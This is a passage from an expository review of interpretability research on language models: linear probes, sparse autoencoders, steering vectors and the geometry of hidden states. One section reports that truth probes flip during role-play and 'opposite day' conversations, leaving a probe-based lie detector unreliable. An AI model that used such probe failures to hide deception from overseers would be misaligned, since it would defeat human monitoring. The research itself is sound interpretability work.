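1. Collect inputs whose label for the concept is known, run the network on them and save the hidden states from one layer.
2. Give each possible label its own list of weights, one per unit. The weighted sum of the units is that label's score, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities.
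3. Adjust these weights by gradient descent until the correct labels get high probabilities. The network itself stays fixed.
4. Measure the accuracy on inputs that the probe has not seen.

If a linear probe has high accuracy, a weighted sum of that layer's activations can recover the concept for the kind of input tested. But the accuracy may have little to do with what the network learned. When one label is much more common than the others, always guessing it scores well, and even a network with random weights preserves some information about its input. Researchers therefore need to compare a probe's accuracy with both baselines.

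### The board in Othello-GPT

Researchers can test probes on the board game Othello because they know the correct board state for every input. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves to predict legal next moves. Small non-linear networks could still recover the colour of each square from the model's hidden states with high accuracy. Linear probes did poorly, so this result looked like a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis.

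Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network but labelled the discs "mine" (the player about to move) and "yours" (the opponent) instead of "black" and "white". The table gives the accuracy per square.

| Probe | Earliest layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white or empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
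| Non-linear: black, white or empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours or empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |
| Linear, on a network with random weights | 37.0% | 37.0% |

Guessing the most likely colour for each square at each move is 61.8% accurate. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same accuracies for "mine" and "yours", from 90.8% to 99.5%, and some success even with a one-layer network.

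A disc's colour depends on both its owner and whose turn it is, which can explain why linear probes work with the labels "mine" and "yours" but not with "black" and "white". Suppose a network has one direction for a disc's owner, with +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and another for whose turn it is, with +1 for black and −1 for white. A black disc then has the coordinates (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and a white one has (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Each colour occupies two opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates black from white, but a non-linear probe can multiply the two coordinates to get the colour. A linear probe could still recognise empty squares. Slightly under half the board is empty on average over a full game, so recognising every empty square and guessing the colour of each disc would score about 73%, close to the 75% that Nanda and colleagues measured.

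Representing discs as "mine" and "yours" is also more useful for the task than representing them as black and white, because the rules are the same for both players and the network can use one procedure for every move. A researcher who tests only for black and white, the colors people see when watching a game, will wrongly conclude that the network has no linear code for the board.

Anyone who may relabel a concept after a probe fails can protect the linear hypothesis from almost any evidence. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravity and has a unit equal to the square of the distance between two objects. We can choose to call that unit a non-linear code for distance or a linear code for squared distance. In Othello-GPT there was an independent reason to accept the new labels. When the team changed a disc's owner by adding a probe direction to the hidden states, the predicted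 moves had 0.10 errors per position when checked against the edited board, compared with 2.72 when the team left the states alone.

The linear code also helped the team trace how the network computes the board state. Some of its attention components attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's. The direction for "empty" points almost opposite to the vectors the first layer writes when someone plays on a square, with an average cosine of −0.86. Linear probes could also identify which discs the latest move had flipped.

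The board representation doesn't account for all of the network's behaviour. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves were often readable in an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough to find legal moves when few squares are empty. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions in these positions, so it may use several methods at once.

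### Facts as linear maps

A relation such as "plays the instrument" connects many subjects to many objects, so a single direction can't represent it. Researchers instead look for one linear map that works for the whole relation. For "Miles Davis plays the trumpet", the map takes the hidden state *s* for "Miles Davis" in a middle layer and approximates the last hidden state *o* before the model outputs "trumpet":

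*o* ≈ *Ws* + *b*.

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, estimated such maps for about two dozen factual relations. They measured how much each unit of *o* changes when each unit of *s* changes slightly, and averaged these sensitivities over eight examples to get *W*, with a scaling factor for each relation. They then used the map to edit other subjects. The *causality* score is the share of these edits that switch the model's answer to the intended one, for instance from "trumpet" to "guitar".

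The study covered three models with public training text, OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and GPT-J, which made it possible to count how often subjects and objects occurred together. In the OLMo models, causality correlated more strongly with these counts (0.82) than with the frequency of the subjects alone (0.66) or the objects alone (0.59). Average causality exceeded 0.9 for relations whose pairs occurred together more than about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B's training text, 2,000 times in GPT-J's and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B's. In the OLMo models, it made little difference whether pairs reached that count early or late in training.

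Models also recall common facts better, so the linear map could simply reflect how well the model recalls the relation. After full training, causality and accuracy on the same relations differed by 11 percentage points on average. The gap was larger for constellations. OLMo-7B gave the right constellation for 84% of stars when shown five examples first, but causality was only 44%. Stars and their constellations occurred together only about 21 times on average. The model evidently retrieves these facts without a good linear map of this kind, and Merullo and colleagues leave open how.

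The link with frequency is strong enough that a regression could use the quality of the linear maps and the model's confidence to estimate how often an object appeared in the training text. About 70% of its estimates for new relations were within a factor of ten of the true count, but some were far off. It overestimated the frequency of the constellation Boötes 346-fold.

### Linear maps for hierarchies

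Linear maps can also connect things to their categories. The earlier right-angle tests covered only next-word vectors and single-word categories. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) uses hidden states from the middle layers and includes longer names, such as "Babe Ruth". It estimates a separate map for each level of a hierarchy, such as from cities to countries, and turns each parent category into a direction by running the map backwards. The predicted parent of "Osaka" is the category whose direction has the largest dot product with the hidden state for "Osaka".

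They estimated the maps on some branches of each tree and tested them on others. For places, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. The results for Llama 3.1 8B are below, next to those of a standard linear classifier.

| Domain | Correct parent, linear map | Correct parent, classifier | Edits that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 93% | 72% | 57% |
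| People | 89% | 63% | 65% |
| Organisms | 72% | 55% | 57% |
| Places | 68% | 55% | 67% |
| Research topics | 52% | 36% | 35% |

The comparison favours the classifier, which was trained on some of the test data because it can't predict a category it has never seen. But the tests covered only relations that the model had already answered correctly in multiple-choice questions. Its errors include placing "dolphin" correctly among the cetaceans but then among the fish.

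Information about hierarchy occupied about 150 to 250 dimensions in models with roughly 3,000 to 5,000 units. These subspaces tended to differ between domains, so there seems to be no single "belongs to" direction that covers both Osaka and dolphins. However, parents and children were arranged similarly inside the subspaces across domains. Hierarchies are therefore linear in a looser sense than language or truth in the two-unit example, because reading them requires a different map for each domain and level.

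### Directions that change between layers

A probe direction is also specific to one layer. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, measured directions for 17 concepts in 29 language models by subtracting the average hidden state without a concept from the average with it. Across successive layers, these two averages move apart and then closer again, sometimes more than once. The directions at the start and end of the main stretch of layers where this happens had an average cosine similarity of 0.285. Estimation error alone would have lowered it only to about 0.97.

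This means that a probe from one layer may fail at another, which is consistent with the linear hypothesis because the hypothesis applies to one layer at a time. Henry's probes from just after such a stretch beat probes from the layer of greatest separation in 69% of cases. Against probes from other layers at similar depth, they won in only 53% of cases, no better than chance, so later layers seem to be better in general and the exact layer matters less. In Othello-GPT, by contrast, probes for different layers pointed in similar directions.

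### Directions that change during a conversation

Even at a fixed layer, a direction can track different things depending on the preceding text. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, using Google's Gemma 3 models, mainly the 27-billion-parameter one. They gave the model yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, each followed by either "Yes" or "No". They then trained a linear probe to use the hidden state at the answer to predict whether that answer was factual. The *margin* is the probe's score for the true answer minus its score for the false one, summed over the questions.

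The probe cleanly separated true from false answers to new questions when there was no earlier conversation. The team then put a short exchange before the questions, in which the user declares an "opposite day" and the model starts giving wrong answers. After this exchange, the probe rated the false answers as more factual than the true ones. A probe for ethical answers also flipped.

One explanation is that the probe had learned to recognise the answer the model is expected to give, which is usually the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on questions both with and without the opposite-day exchange, so that it had to identify true answers in both cases. They tested this probe on two longer conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and another in which the model ends up describing itself as a god. The margins for general questions stayed roughly the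 same throughout. The margins for questions about the conversation's topic flipped, and by the end the probe classed statements as true that it had classed as false at the start.

The conversations came from other models or from a script, and Gemma received them as if it had taken part. A live conversation with Gemma about consciousness gave similar results. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin shifted back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories on related themes had much less effect. The changes were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter model and small in the 4-billion-parameter model.

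Lampinen and colleagues favour a role-play explanation, in which the hidden states adapt to the part that the conversation assigns to the model. If they are right, the direction might always track what the current speaker would assert, just as Othello-GPT's directions track the current player's discs, and "factual" would be the wrong name for it. The experiments don't distinguish this from a real change in how the model encodes truth. In either case, a lie detector built from the probe would fail in the conversations where it is most needed.

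The study covers few conversations, and it treats the denial that a model has experiences as factual, which is debatable. It included the chakra conversation to avoid that problem. The probe also reads hidden states after the answer has appeared, so it can't show that the model used those states to choose the answer.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes can find only the concepts that someone thought to label. Sparse autoencoders look for directions without labels, on the assumption that only a few of a model's many concepts are present in any one input. The network has two steps:

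*f* = ReLU(*Ex*), then reconstruction = *Df*.

Here *x* is a hidden state, and *f* is a much longer list that says how active each dictionary entry is. Each column of *D* is the direction of one entry. Training adjusts *E* and *D* to minimise

squared reconstruction error + *λ* × number of active entries,

usually with a smoother substitute for the count, because gradient descent can't work with a count directly. A larger *λ* gives fewer active entries but a worse reconstruction. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate an entry most strongly and try to name what they have in common. Lee and colleagues list early examples such as an entry for words beginning with "w" and one for the Golden Gate Bridge, which also made the model Claude 3 Sonnet talk about the bridge when researchers turned it up.

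An autoencoder can reconstruct hidden states well with few active entries even if those entries aren't the network's own concepts. In the pentagon from the toy model of superposition, concepts 1 and 3 together produce the same hidden state as a weaker concept 2. Even an autoencoder with the five correct directions would represent that state as concept 2, because concept 2 alone reconstructs it perfectly and one active entry has a smaller sparsity penalty than two. The autoencoder also computes each entry with a weighted sum followed by a ReLU, and Garg and colleagues proved that this kind of readout cannot match the best non-linear decoders.

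Networks with random weights are a useful control, because autoencoder results that look the same on a random network can't be evidence of what training taught the model. The extra overlap that Borobia and colleagues found in dictionaries from trained models, compared with random ones, is evidence of learned structure in the dictionary as a whole, but it doesn't validate any particular entry. Retraining the autoencoder from different random starts tests single entries, because an entry that appears in only one run may reflect the autoencoder more than the network.

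### Can people recognise the directions?

Dictionary directions are supposed to be easier to interpret than single units. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024; first titled *Local vs distributed representations*) tested this with 481 participants and two image networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit or a dictionary direction, nine that didn't, and two new images. They had to choose the new image that belonged with the first nine, so guessing would be right half the time.

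The team learned the dictionaries with *non-negative matrix factorisation*, which also rebuilds hidden states from a few directions but allows no negative numbers. They preferred it to sparse autoencoders partly because it is less sensitive to training settings. For each of 80 units per network, they learned ten directions from the 300 images that activated the unit most, then tested the direction that was most often the strongest on those images.

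In the original version of the task, participants could sometimes answer correctly by recognising categories. If all nine contrasting images showed monkeys, for example, they could pick the image without a monkey. The second and third experiments therefore drew both sets of images from matching categories where possible.

| Experiment | Dictionary directions | Single units |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original task | 83.5% | 78.8% |
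| ResNet50, matched categories | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| VGG16, matched categories | 81.5% | 77.1% |

The directions affected the networks' decisions at least as much as the units did, so the advantage didn't come from choosing clear but irrelevant patterns. Accuracy with dictionary directions was also higher in deeper layers, while single units showed at most a weak trend. ResNet50 did significantly better than VGG16 with dictionary directions, but the two networks didn't differ significantly with single units. ResNet50's directions were spread over more units, so studying its units one at a time probably makes it look harder to interpret than it is.

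Single units are still more interpretable than arbitrary directions. *Network Dissection* (2017) found that randomly rotating a layer in the image network AlexNet made its directions less interpretable, and that larger rotations had a larger effect. This fits the earlier point that applying a non-linear function to each unit can make the unit axes special. Together, the two studies suggest that concepts partly line up with units but match a learned dictionary better.

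Colin and colleagues measured only whether people can spot a pattern in strongly activating images, and they built a small dictionary for each unit rather than one for a whole layer. How the network was trained may also matter. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, tested sparse autoencoder entries from vision transformers. People found it harder to predict where an entry would be active when the network had been trained without labels than with them.

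### The circle of weekdays

Some concepts need more than one direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to search for such concepts in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. If a concept fills a plane, two dictionary entries are enough to describe it, but both would have to be active for most inputs, which the sparsity penalty discourages. The autoencoder is more likely to learn many entries that point in slightly different directions within the plane. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped entries with high cosine similarity, rebuilt the hidden states from one group at a time and plotted the results. In both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months of the year formed circles in calendar order. GPT-2 also had a circle for the years of the twentieth century.

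Seven evenly spaced days are about 51 degrees apart. Along Monday's direction, the readings are:

| Day | Reading |
|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 |
| Sunday, Tuesday | 0.62 |
| Saturday, Wednesday | −0.22 |
| Friday, Thursday | −0.90 |

A linear probe can therefore tell Monday from the other days with a threshold of 0.8, and a similar probe works for each of the other days. But the Monday probe gives Sunday and Tuesday the same reading. Tilting its direction slightly towards Tuesday breaks the ties but puts the days in the order Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday. No direction gives readings that follow the order of the calendar. The circle is therefore a counterexample if the concept is "day of the week", but not if it is "Monday or not".

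Placing the days of the week on a circle makes it convenient to calculate with dates. A rotation of about 103 degrees, which is a linear map, moves every day forward by two, including Saturday to Monday. If the days were on a line from 1 to 7, adding 2 to Saturday would give a number greater than 7. Engels and colleagues found evidence that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use their circles for such problems.

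They also reported that phrases for early or late times of day shifted a weekday towards the previous or next one, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with sentences such as "It was {time} on {day}." They found the same shifts, but of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Almost all the variation with clock time lay outside the plane of the circle, mainly along a direction nearly perpendicular to it. Moving a hidden state around the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted, while moving it along the out-of-plane part of the difference between early and late times changed the prediction by one to two hours.

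The gaps between days also stayed empty in ordinary web text. Different contexts moved all seven days together without rotating them. When a sentence left the day uncertain, the hidden state mostly moved along the line from the centre to one of the days rather than round the circle. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle.

### Helices and magnitude codes

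Kantamneni and Tegmark, whose work Lee and colleagues review, found that several language models arrange the numbers in two-digit addition problems along a helix, which combines a circle with a straight line. In a simple version, the number *n* has a height of *n* and an angle of 36*n* degrees, so one full turn takes ten steps. A single direction is enough to represent the number's size, but representing its last digit takes a plane. The numbers 27 and 37 have the same angle and differ only in height. Adding 5 to 27 raises the height to 32 and makes half a turn, from the angle for a final 7 to the angle for a final 2.

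Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, can use a code in which the length of a vector matters as well as its direction. Lee and colleagues report that Csordás and colleagues found such a code for the positions of items in a sequence. For example, a network could store two-letter sequences by giving the first letter a strength of 1 and the second a strength of 0.1, with one direction for *a* and another for *b*.

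| Sequence | Strength along *a* | Strength along *b* |
|---|---|---|
| *aa* | 1.1 | 0 |
| *ab* | 1 | 0.1 |
| *ba* | 0.1 | 1 |
| *bb* | 0 | 1.1 |

These four points lie on a straight line in the order shown. A linear probe can read the first letter by cutting the line in the middle. The second letter alternates between *a* and *b* along the line, so no linear probe can read it. A non-linear decoder can identify the stronger letter, subtract it and then read what remains.

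### Several directions per concept

Engels and colleagues propose a broader version of the linear hypothesis that covers both circles and the helix. A hidden state is still a sum of concepts, but each concept contributes a short list of numbers along several directions instead of one number along one direction. For weekdays, the list is the cosine and sine of the day's angle. The circle is linear in the sense that it lies in a flat plane, and it can be added to other concepts just as a single direction can.

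They allow a concept several directions only if it is *irreducible*, meaning that no rotation and shift splits it into two parts that vary independently or are never active together. Latitude and longitude might vary independently, and would then count as two concepts. The two coordinates of a continuous circle can't be independent however one rotates the axes, because knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other. Without this restriction, any code would fit the definition, since a concept allowed 4,096 directions can use the whole hidden state of a model with 4,096 units.

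The results of Gupta and colleagues make it less clear that the days of the week need the broader version. Seven separate states could be seven yes/no concepts that share a plane, as five concepts do in the pentagon, with distance from the centre giving the strength of each. But ordinary superposition would not explain why the days are in calendar order or why a rotation can be used to count forward.

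Extra directions don't help with the magnitude code because both letters of the sequence use the same plane, and no rotation gives the second letter its own part of it. Treating the whole sequence as a single two-dimensional concept would prevent a researcher from reading or changing one letter separately from the other.

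## Changing hidden states and watching the output

A linear probe can find a concept that the network never uses. Suppose one unit encodes the length of a sentence, but every later layer gives that unit a weight of zero. A probe would read the length perfectly, yet changing the unit would have no effect on the output. Researchers therefore also *intervene* by changing a hidden state partway through a run, letting the remaining layers continue from there, and comparing the output with that of an unchanged run. Everything else stays the same, so any difference in the output comes from the edit. Nanda and colleagues tested their directions for Othello discs this way.

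An intervention may create a hidden state that no input would ever produce, in which case the model's response may reveal little about how it handles ordinary text.

### Computing a steering vector

*Steering* means adding a vector to a hidden state to change the output. The best-known example, from 2024, used a Golden Gate Bridge feature that a sparse autoencoder found in Claude 3 Sonnet. Most studies of reliability use a simpler method that needs only pairs of examples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) illustrates this method with short-sightedness.

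1. Take a question with two options, such as $10 now or $100 after a week. Make two copies, one ending with the short-sighted answer and the other with the patient one.
2. Run the model on both copies and save the hidden state at the answer's letter. Subtract the patient state from the short-sighted one.
3. Average these differences over many questions. The average is the steering vector *s*.
4. When the model answers a new question, replace the hidden state *h* at the same layer with *h* + *λs*, where *λ* sets the strength.

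Steering works on a question if it raises the short-sighted answer's score, the number that goes into softmax, relative to the patient answer's score.

### Why steering often fails

Braun tested steering vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, with 250 questions for each vector. The vectors worked on average, but they moved the scores in the wrong direction on about a third of the test questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

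Changing the prompts did not solve the problem. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), a shorter paper on the same experiments, compares seven ways of writing the examples, some with added instructions or demonstrations. No format was clearly best. Vectors made from different formats for the same behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but the formats still tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. So the problem probably comes from how the model represents the behaviour, and vectors pointing in different directions can have similar effects.

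Two geometric measurements predicted which behaviours would be easy to steer. One is how closely the individual differences from step 2 align with their average, the steering vector. This measurement can overstate how well the differences agree with each other. If they all have length 1 and each pair has cosine *c*, each difference has a cosine of about √*c* with the average of a large number of them. A cosine of 0.3 with the steering vector therefore corresponds to a cosine of only 0.09 between the differences for two questions.

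The other measurement is how well the two groups of states, such as short-sighted and patient ones, separate along the steering vector. The groups formed distinct clusters for behaviours that were easy to steer, but overlapped heavily for hard ones.

Vector length may explain part of the link with the average effect. Behaviours that were easier to steer also had longer difference vectors, and a longer vector moves the state further at the same *λ*. But length alone wouldn't explain why fewer questions moved the wrong way.

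Braun also found that other linear classifiers could separate the two groups almost completely, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. But each classifier was fitted to 1,000 states of 4,096 units each and then evaluated on those same states. With so many more units than states, some weighted sum will almost always separate the groups, whatever the labels, so this result doesn't show that the model represents these behaviours linearly along some other direction.

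Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the comparison to six newer models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

squared length of *s* / (total variance of the positive states + total variance of the negative states).

The ratio's correlation with steerability was between 0.69 and 0.82 in every model, and it remained high after controlling for the dataset or the layer. An experiment to find out why used artificial states built from known, overlapping directions. In these states, the ratio closely tracked how well the steering vector matched the true direction (rank correlation 0.91), but had no relation to the largest overlap between directions (−0.01). This suggests that steering fails when the averages don't isolate the right direction, rather than because of superposition itself. The evidence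 from real models is only correlational, though, and all of it comes from multiple-choice questions.

A direction that separates the examples perfectly may still be the wrong one to push along. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports directions that detect a concept but suppress it when used for steering. To see how this is possible, suppose the hidden state is (3, 1) when a concept is present and (0, 0) when it is absent, and the later layers compute unit 1 minus twice unit 2. The result is 1 with the concept and 0 without it. Unit 2 alone detects the concept without error, but increasing unit 2 lowers the result.

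A probe or steering vector may also track something other than the concept it is named after. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that in question answering, probes and steering vectors track which answers the model assigns high probability. When the experiments separated the concept's label from the likely answer, the effects of steering weakened or reversed. Similarly, in the opposite-day conversations, a probe for true answers began to score false ones higher.

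### Do steering vectors match dictionary entries?

If a steering vector and a sparse autoencoder both find the model's own direction for a concept, they should agree. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, tested this for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B-IT, using four steering methods at five layers. Shukla decomposed each steering vector into dictionary entries and checked whether the entry for the intended concept was among the top 20. It was there at most 0.4% of the time, not significantly better than chance for any combination of method and layer. Vectors trained by gradient descent changed the model's behaviour most but were nearly perpendicular to the matching entries.

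The steering vectors may be the problem. Shukla found that when vectors computed without such training did resemble dictionary entries, those entries were mostly about formatting and syntax. This could be because of how such vectors are built. Most of the concepts come from AxBench, a collection of steering tests, and *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) computed difference vectors for AxBench concepts in another model. Concepts in the same genre, such as ordinary text, shared one set of negative examples, and their vectors had a median cosine of 0.73 with each other. If every pair had exactly this cosine, 73% of each vector's squared length would lie along a direction common to the genre, and 27% would be specific to the concept.

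That remainder still contains information. In the same study, a method generated texts from each vector, and a judge tried to pick the vector's concept from a short list after reading them. For AxBench's text concepts, the judge picked correctly 97% of the time, even though the alternatives came from the same genre. For vectors trained by gradient descent to produce a behaviour, it picked correctly 86% of the time. This task is much easier than finding one entry in a dictionary of thousands, but the results make it unlikely that steering vectors contain no information about their concepts.

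The autoencoder could also be the problem. It learns to rebuild whole hidden states, in which a concept is either absent or present to some degree. A steering vector is a difference between states, so some concepts have negative strengths in it, which the encoder's ReLU sets to zero. The limit of 20 entries may also be too strict. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) decomposed vectors for five traits, such as autonomy and persistence, and needed 48 to 113 of 16,384 entries to account for half of each vector's squared length.

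The label on a dictionary entry may also be wrong. Researchers usually name an entry after the inputs that activate it, but those inputs aren't evidence of how the network uses the entry. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats steering as a better test of the label. It scores the steered texts on fluency, following the instruction and including the concept, and combines the scores so that a zero on any of them gives zero overall. When the steering strength was chosen separately for each entry, autoencoder entries could outperform simpler steering methods. So at least some entries control the concept they are named after.

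Both the vectors and the autoencoder probably contribute to the mismatch, and Shukla's test can't separate their effects. But the test does undermine the common inference that a vector which produces a behaviour must be the model's representation of that behaviour. The study of five traits is further evidence against this inference. Its steering vectors were nearly perpendicular, with cosines of at most 0.086, but they all shifted behaviour along much the same axis, which was how independently the model acted.

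### Steering along a curve

Adding a fixed vector moves a hidden state in a straight line. If the states for different values of a concept lie on a curve, a straight line between two of them passes through states the model doesn't normally produce.

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found such curves in Llama-3.2-1B. They gave the model long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve, such as one with an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the bell curve, so one can measure the output's average and standard deviation after each edit. When the team varied the average from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the hidden states formed a smooth curve. Varying the standard deviation alone gave another curve.

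They then tried to move the model's average from 300 to 500. The usual method subtracts the mean hidden state for 300 from the one for 700 and adds half the difference. This shifted the average but also made the output much more spread out. When they instead moved the states along a smooth curve fitted through the mean states for the values in between, the spread stayed close to 100.

To see the problem, suppose the states for 300, 500 and 700 lie on a semicircle, at (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The midpoint of the straight line from 300 to 700 is (0, 0), which is as far from the state for 500 as from the other two.

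Apart from the rescaling just before the output step, the output formula would also work with last-layer states on a straight line. For a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the log probability of a number *x* is −(*x* − *μ*)²/(2*σ*²) plus a constant. Expanding the square gives only one term that contains both *x* and *μ*, which is *μx*/*σ*², and it is proportional to *μ*. The curve is therefore something this model learned, and other models or concepts might not have one.

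A linear classifier could also identify the correct average from nine options, with 87% accuracy at the earliest layer and 99% at the last. But a probe trained to tell 300 from 350 became less accurate on pairs further along the curve. Steering in a straight line from one value's probe weights to another's also distorted the spread. A version that changed direction along the way kept the spread stable only between about 300 and 500.

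Curves like this are compatible with the proposal by Engels and colleagues that a concept can occupy several directions, as long as different concepts still add up. But when Sarfati and colleagues tried to rebuild the states for all combinations of average and spread by adding one curve for each, the two did not add up. Editing either property correctly therefore requires knowing the other. They found similar curves in several other models, but only for lists of numbers. Concepts in ordinary language are harder to test because they usually have no scale like 300 to 700 to follow.

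### Moving from one state to another

Steering moves a hidden state along a chosen direction. Researchers can also move gradually from one real hidden state to another, which directly tests how much a given distance affects the output. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) did this with pairs of prompts in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*.

Let *A* and *B* be the hidden states for the two prompts after the first layer, at the last position. For a number *α* between 0 and 1, the point *A* + *α*(*B* − *A*) lies on the straight line between them. The team ran the model on the first prompt, replaced *A* with this point (a technique known as *patching*), and let the remaining layers finish. They then measured

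*d*(*α*) = ‖*F*(*A*) − *F*(*A* + *α*(*B* − *A*))‖,

where *F* gives the state after the last layer and the bars stand for Euclidean distance. They repeated this for 50 evenly spaced values of *α* and divided each result by *d*(1), so that every curve runs from 0 to 1. If equal distances had equal effects, the curve would be a straight line.

In the small model Qwen2-0.5B, some pairs of prompts gave nearly straight lines, such as "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of" followed by either "mist" or "dust". Other pairs, such as "The house at the end of the street was" followed by either "very" or "in", gave a flat stretch, a sudden jump and another flat stretch. The gap between the scores of the two prompts' most likely next words jumped in much the same way, so the effect isn't limited to the internal states. Janiak and colleagues call the flat stretches *stable regions*, and others call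 them plateaus.

They call pairs with jumps dissimilar and pairs without them similar, and suggest that the regions follow differences in meaning. Their examples fit better with differences in what comes next. One "dissimilar" pair ends in "to call her" and "to call him", which people would probably consider close in meaning, but the model's top prediction was "mom" after the first and a full stop after the second. With only three hand-written pairs of each kind, the evidence for a link with meaning is suggestive at best, though a larger analysis of automatically selected pairs also suggested one.

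The evidence for the jumps themselves is stronger. The team repeated the experiment on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books, using OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Models with random weights gave nearly straight lines. The jump grew steeper during training and was steeper in larger models. Between one prompt and another, hundreds or thousands of gates inside the network switched sign, but the output typically jumped only once, so the jump is not just the effect of a single unit switching on.

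Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma. In the larger Qwen2 models, the contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was smaller, perhaps because more capable models make finer distinctions between similar prompts. Replacing states after the seventh layer instead of the first gave smoother curves, though they still had a clear jump.

### Equal distances, unequal effects

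An S-shaped curve shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the output changes from 0 to 1 according to 1/(1 + exp(−20(*α* − 0.5))). The three steps below cover the same distance between hidden states.

| Step in *α* | Change in output |
|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.002 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.46 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.002 |

The middle step has more than 200 times the effect of the others. Two very close states can therefore lead to different outputs if a boundary separates them, and two distant states can lead to nearly the same output if they are in the same region.

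One response is to measure the distance between hidden states by its effect on the output. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with the *Fisher information metric*. At the last layer, a small change to the hidden state changes the score of every possible next word. Under this metric, the squared length of the hidden state change is the variance of these score changes, with each word weighted by its current probability. If all the scores rise by the same amount, the probabilities stay the same and the variance is zero.

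If only two words are possible and a step raises the score of one of them by *t*, the squared length of the step is *p*(1 − *p*)*t*², where *p* is that word's probability. This is 0.25*t*² when both words are equally likely, but only about 0.01*t*², roughly 25 times smaller, when one of them has a probability of 99%. The causal inner product uses the same matrix at every state, so it gives the step the same length in both cases.

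This measure predicts the effects of small edits very accurately. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) compared predicted and actual changes in the output across 11 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and the median ratio between the two was 1.000. But the prediction is local, so a measurement in the middle of a plateau gives almost no information about the distance to the next jump.

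### Why plateaus might exist

Superposition is one possible explanation. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, the ReLU removed much of the interference between overlapping directions. If language models do something similar at many layers, small changes to a hidden state should fade before they affect the output, while larger ones should not. The theory also predicts that changes along real concept directions affect the output more easily than changes along arbitrary mixtures of them, which look more like noise.

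Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction, mainly in Gemma-2-9B. They rotated hidden states at an early layer towards a direction, such as the one from poor to wealthy or from female to male, and recorded the angle at which the output left its plateau. Then they did the same for mixtures of two directions. If *x* and *y* are the amounts of each direction in the mixture that just breaks the plateau, each divided by the amount needed when that direction acts alone, the results fit

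*x*ᵖ + *y*ᵖ = 1.

With *p* = 2, only the overall size of the change matters, so an equal mixture works as well as a single direction. With a larger *p*, the mixture has to be pushed further. The median *p* was 2.30 for directions computed from pairs of prompts and 2.19 for the most active autoencoder entries. Random directions gave 2.02, as did averaged differences between unrelated hidden states, a stricter control because they share the statistics of real states. For directions computed from pairs of prompts, *p* also stayed above 2 in five other models.

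The difference is consistent but small. With *p* = 2.3, an equal mixture has to go only about 5% further than a single direction, whereas completely independent thresholds would require 41%. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim expect the true value of *p* to be higher, because their directions only approximate the ones the model uses. In a toy network with known concepts, *p* was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions, but only 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to them.

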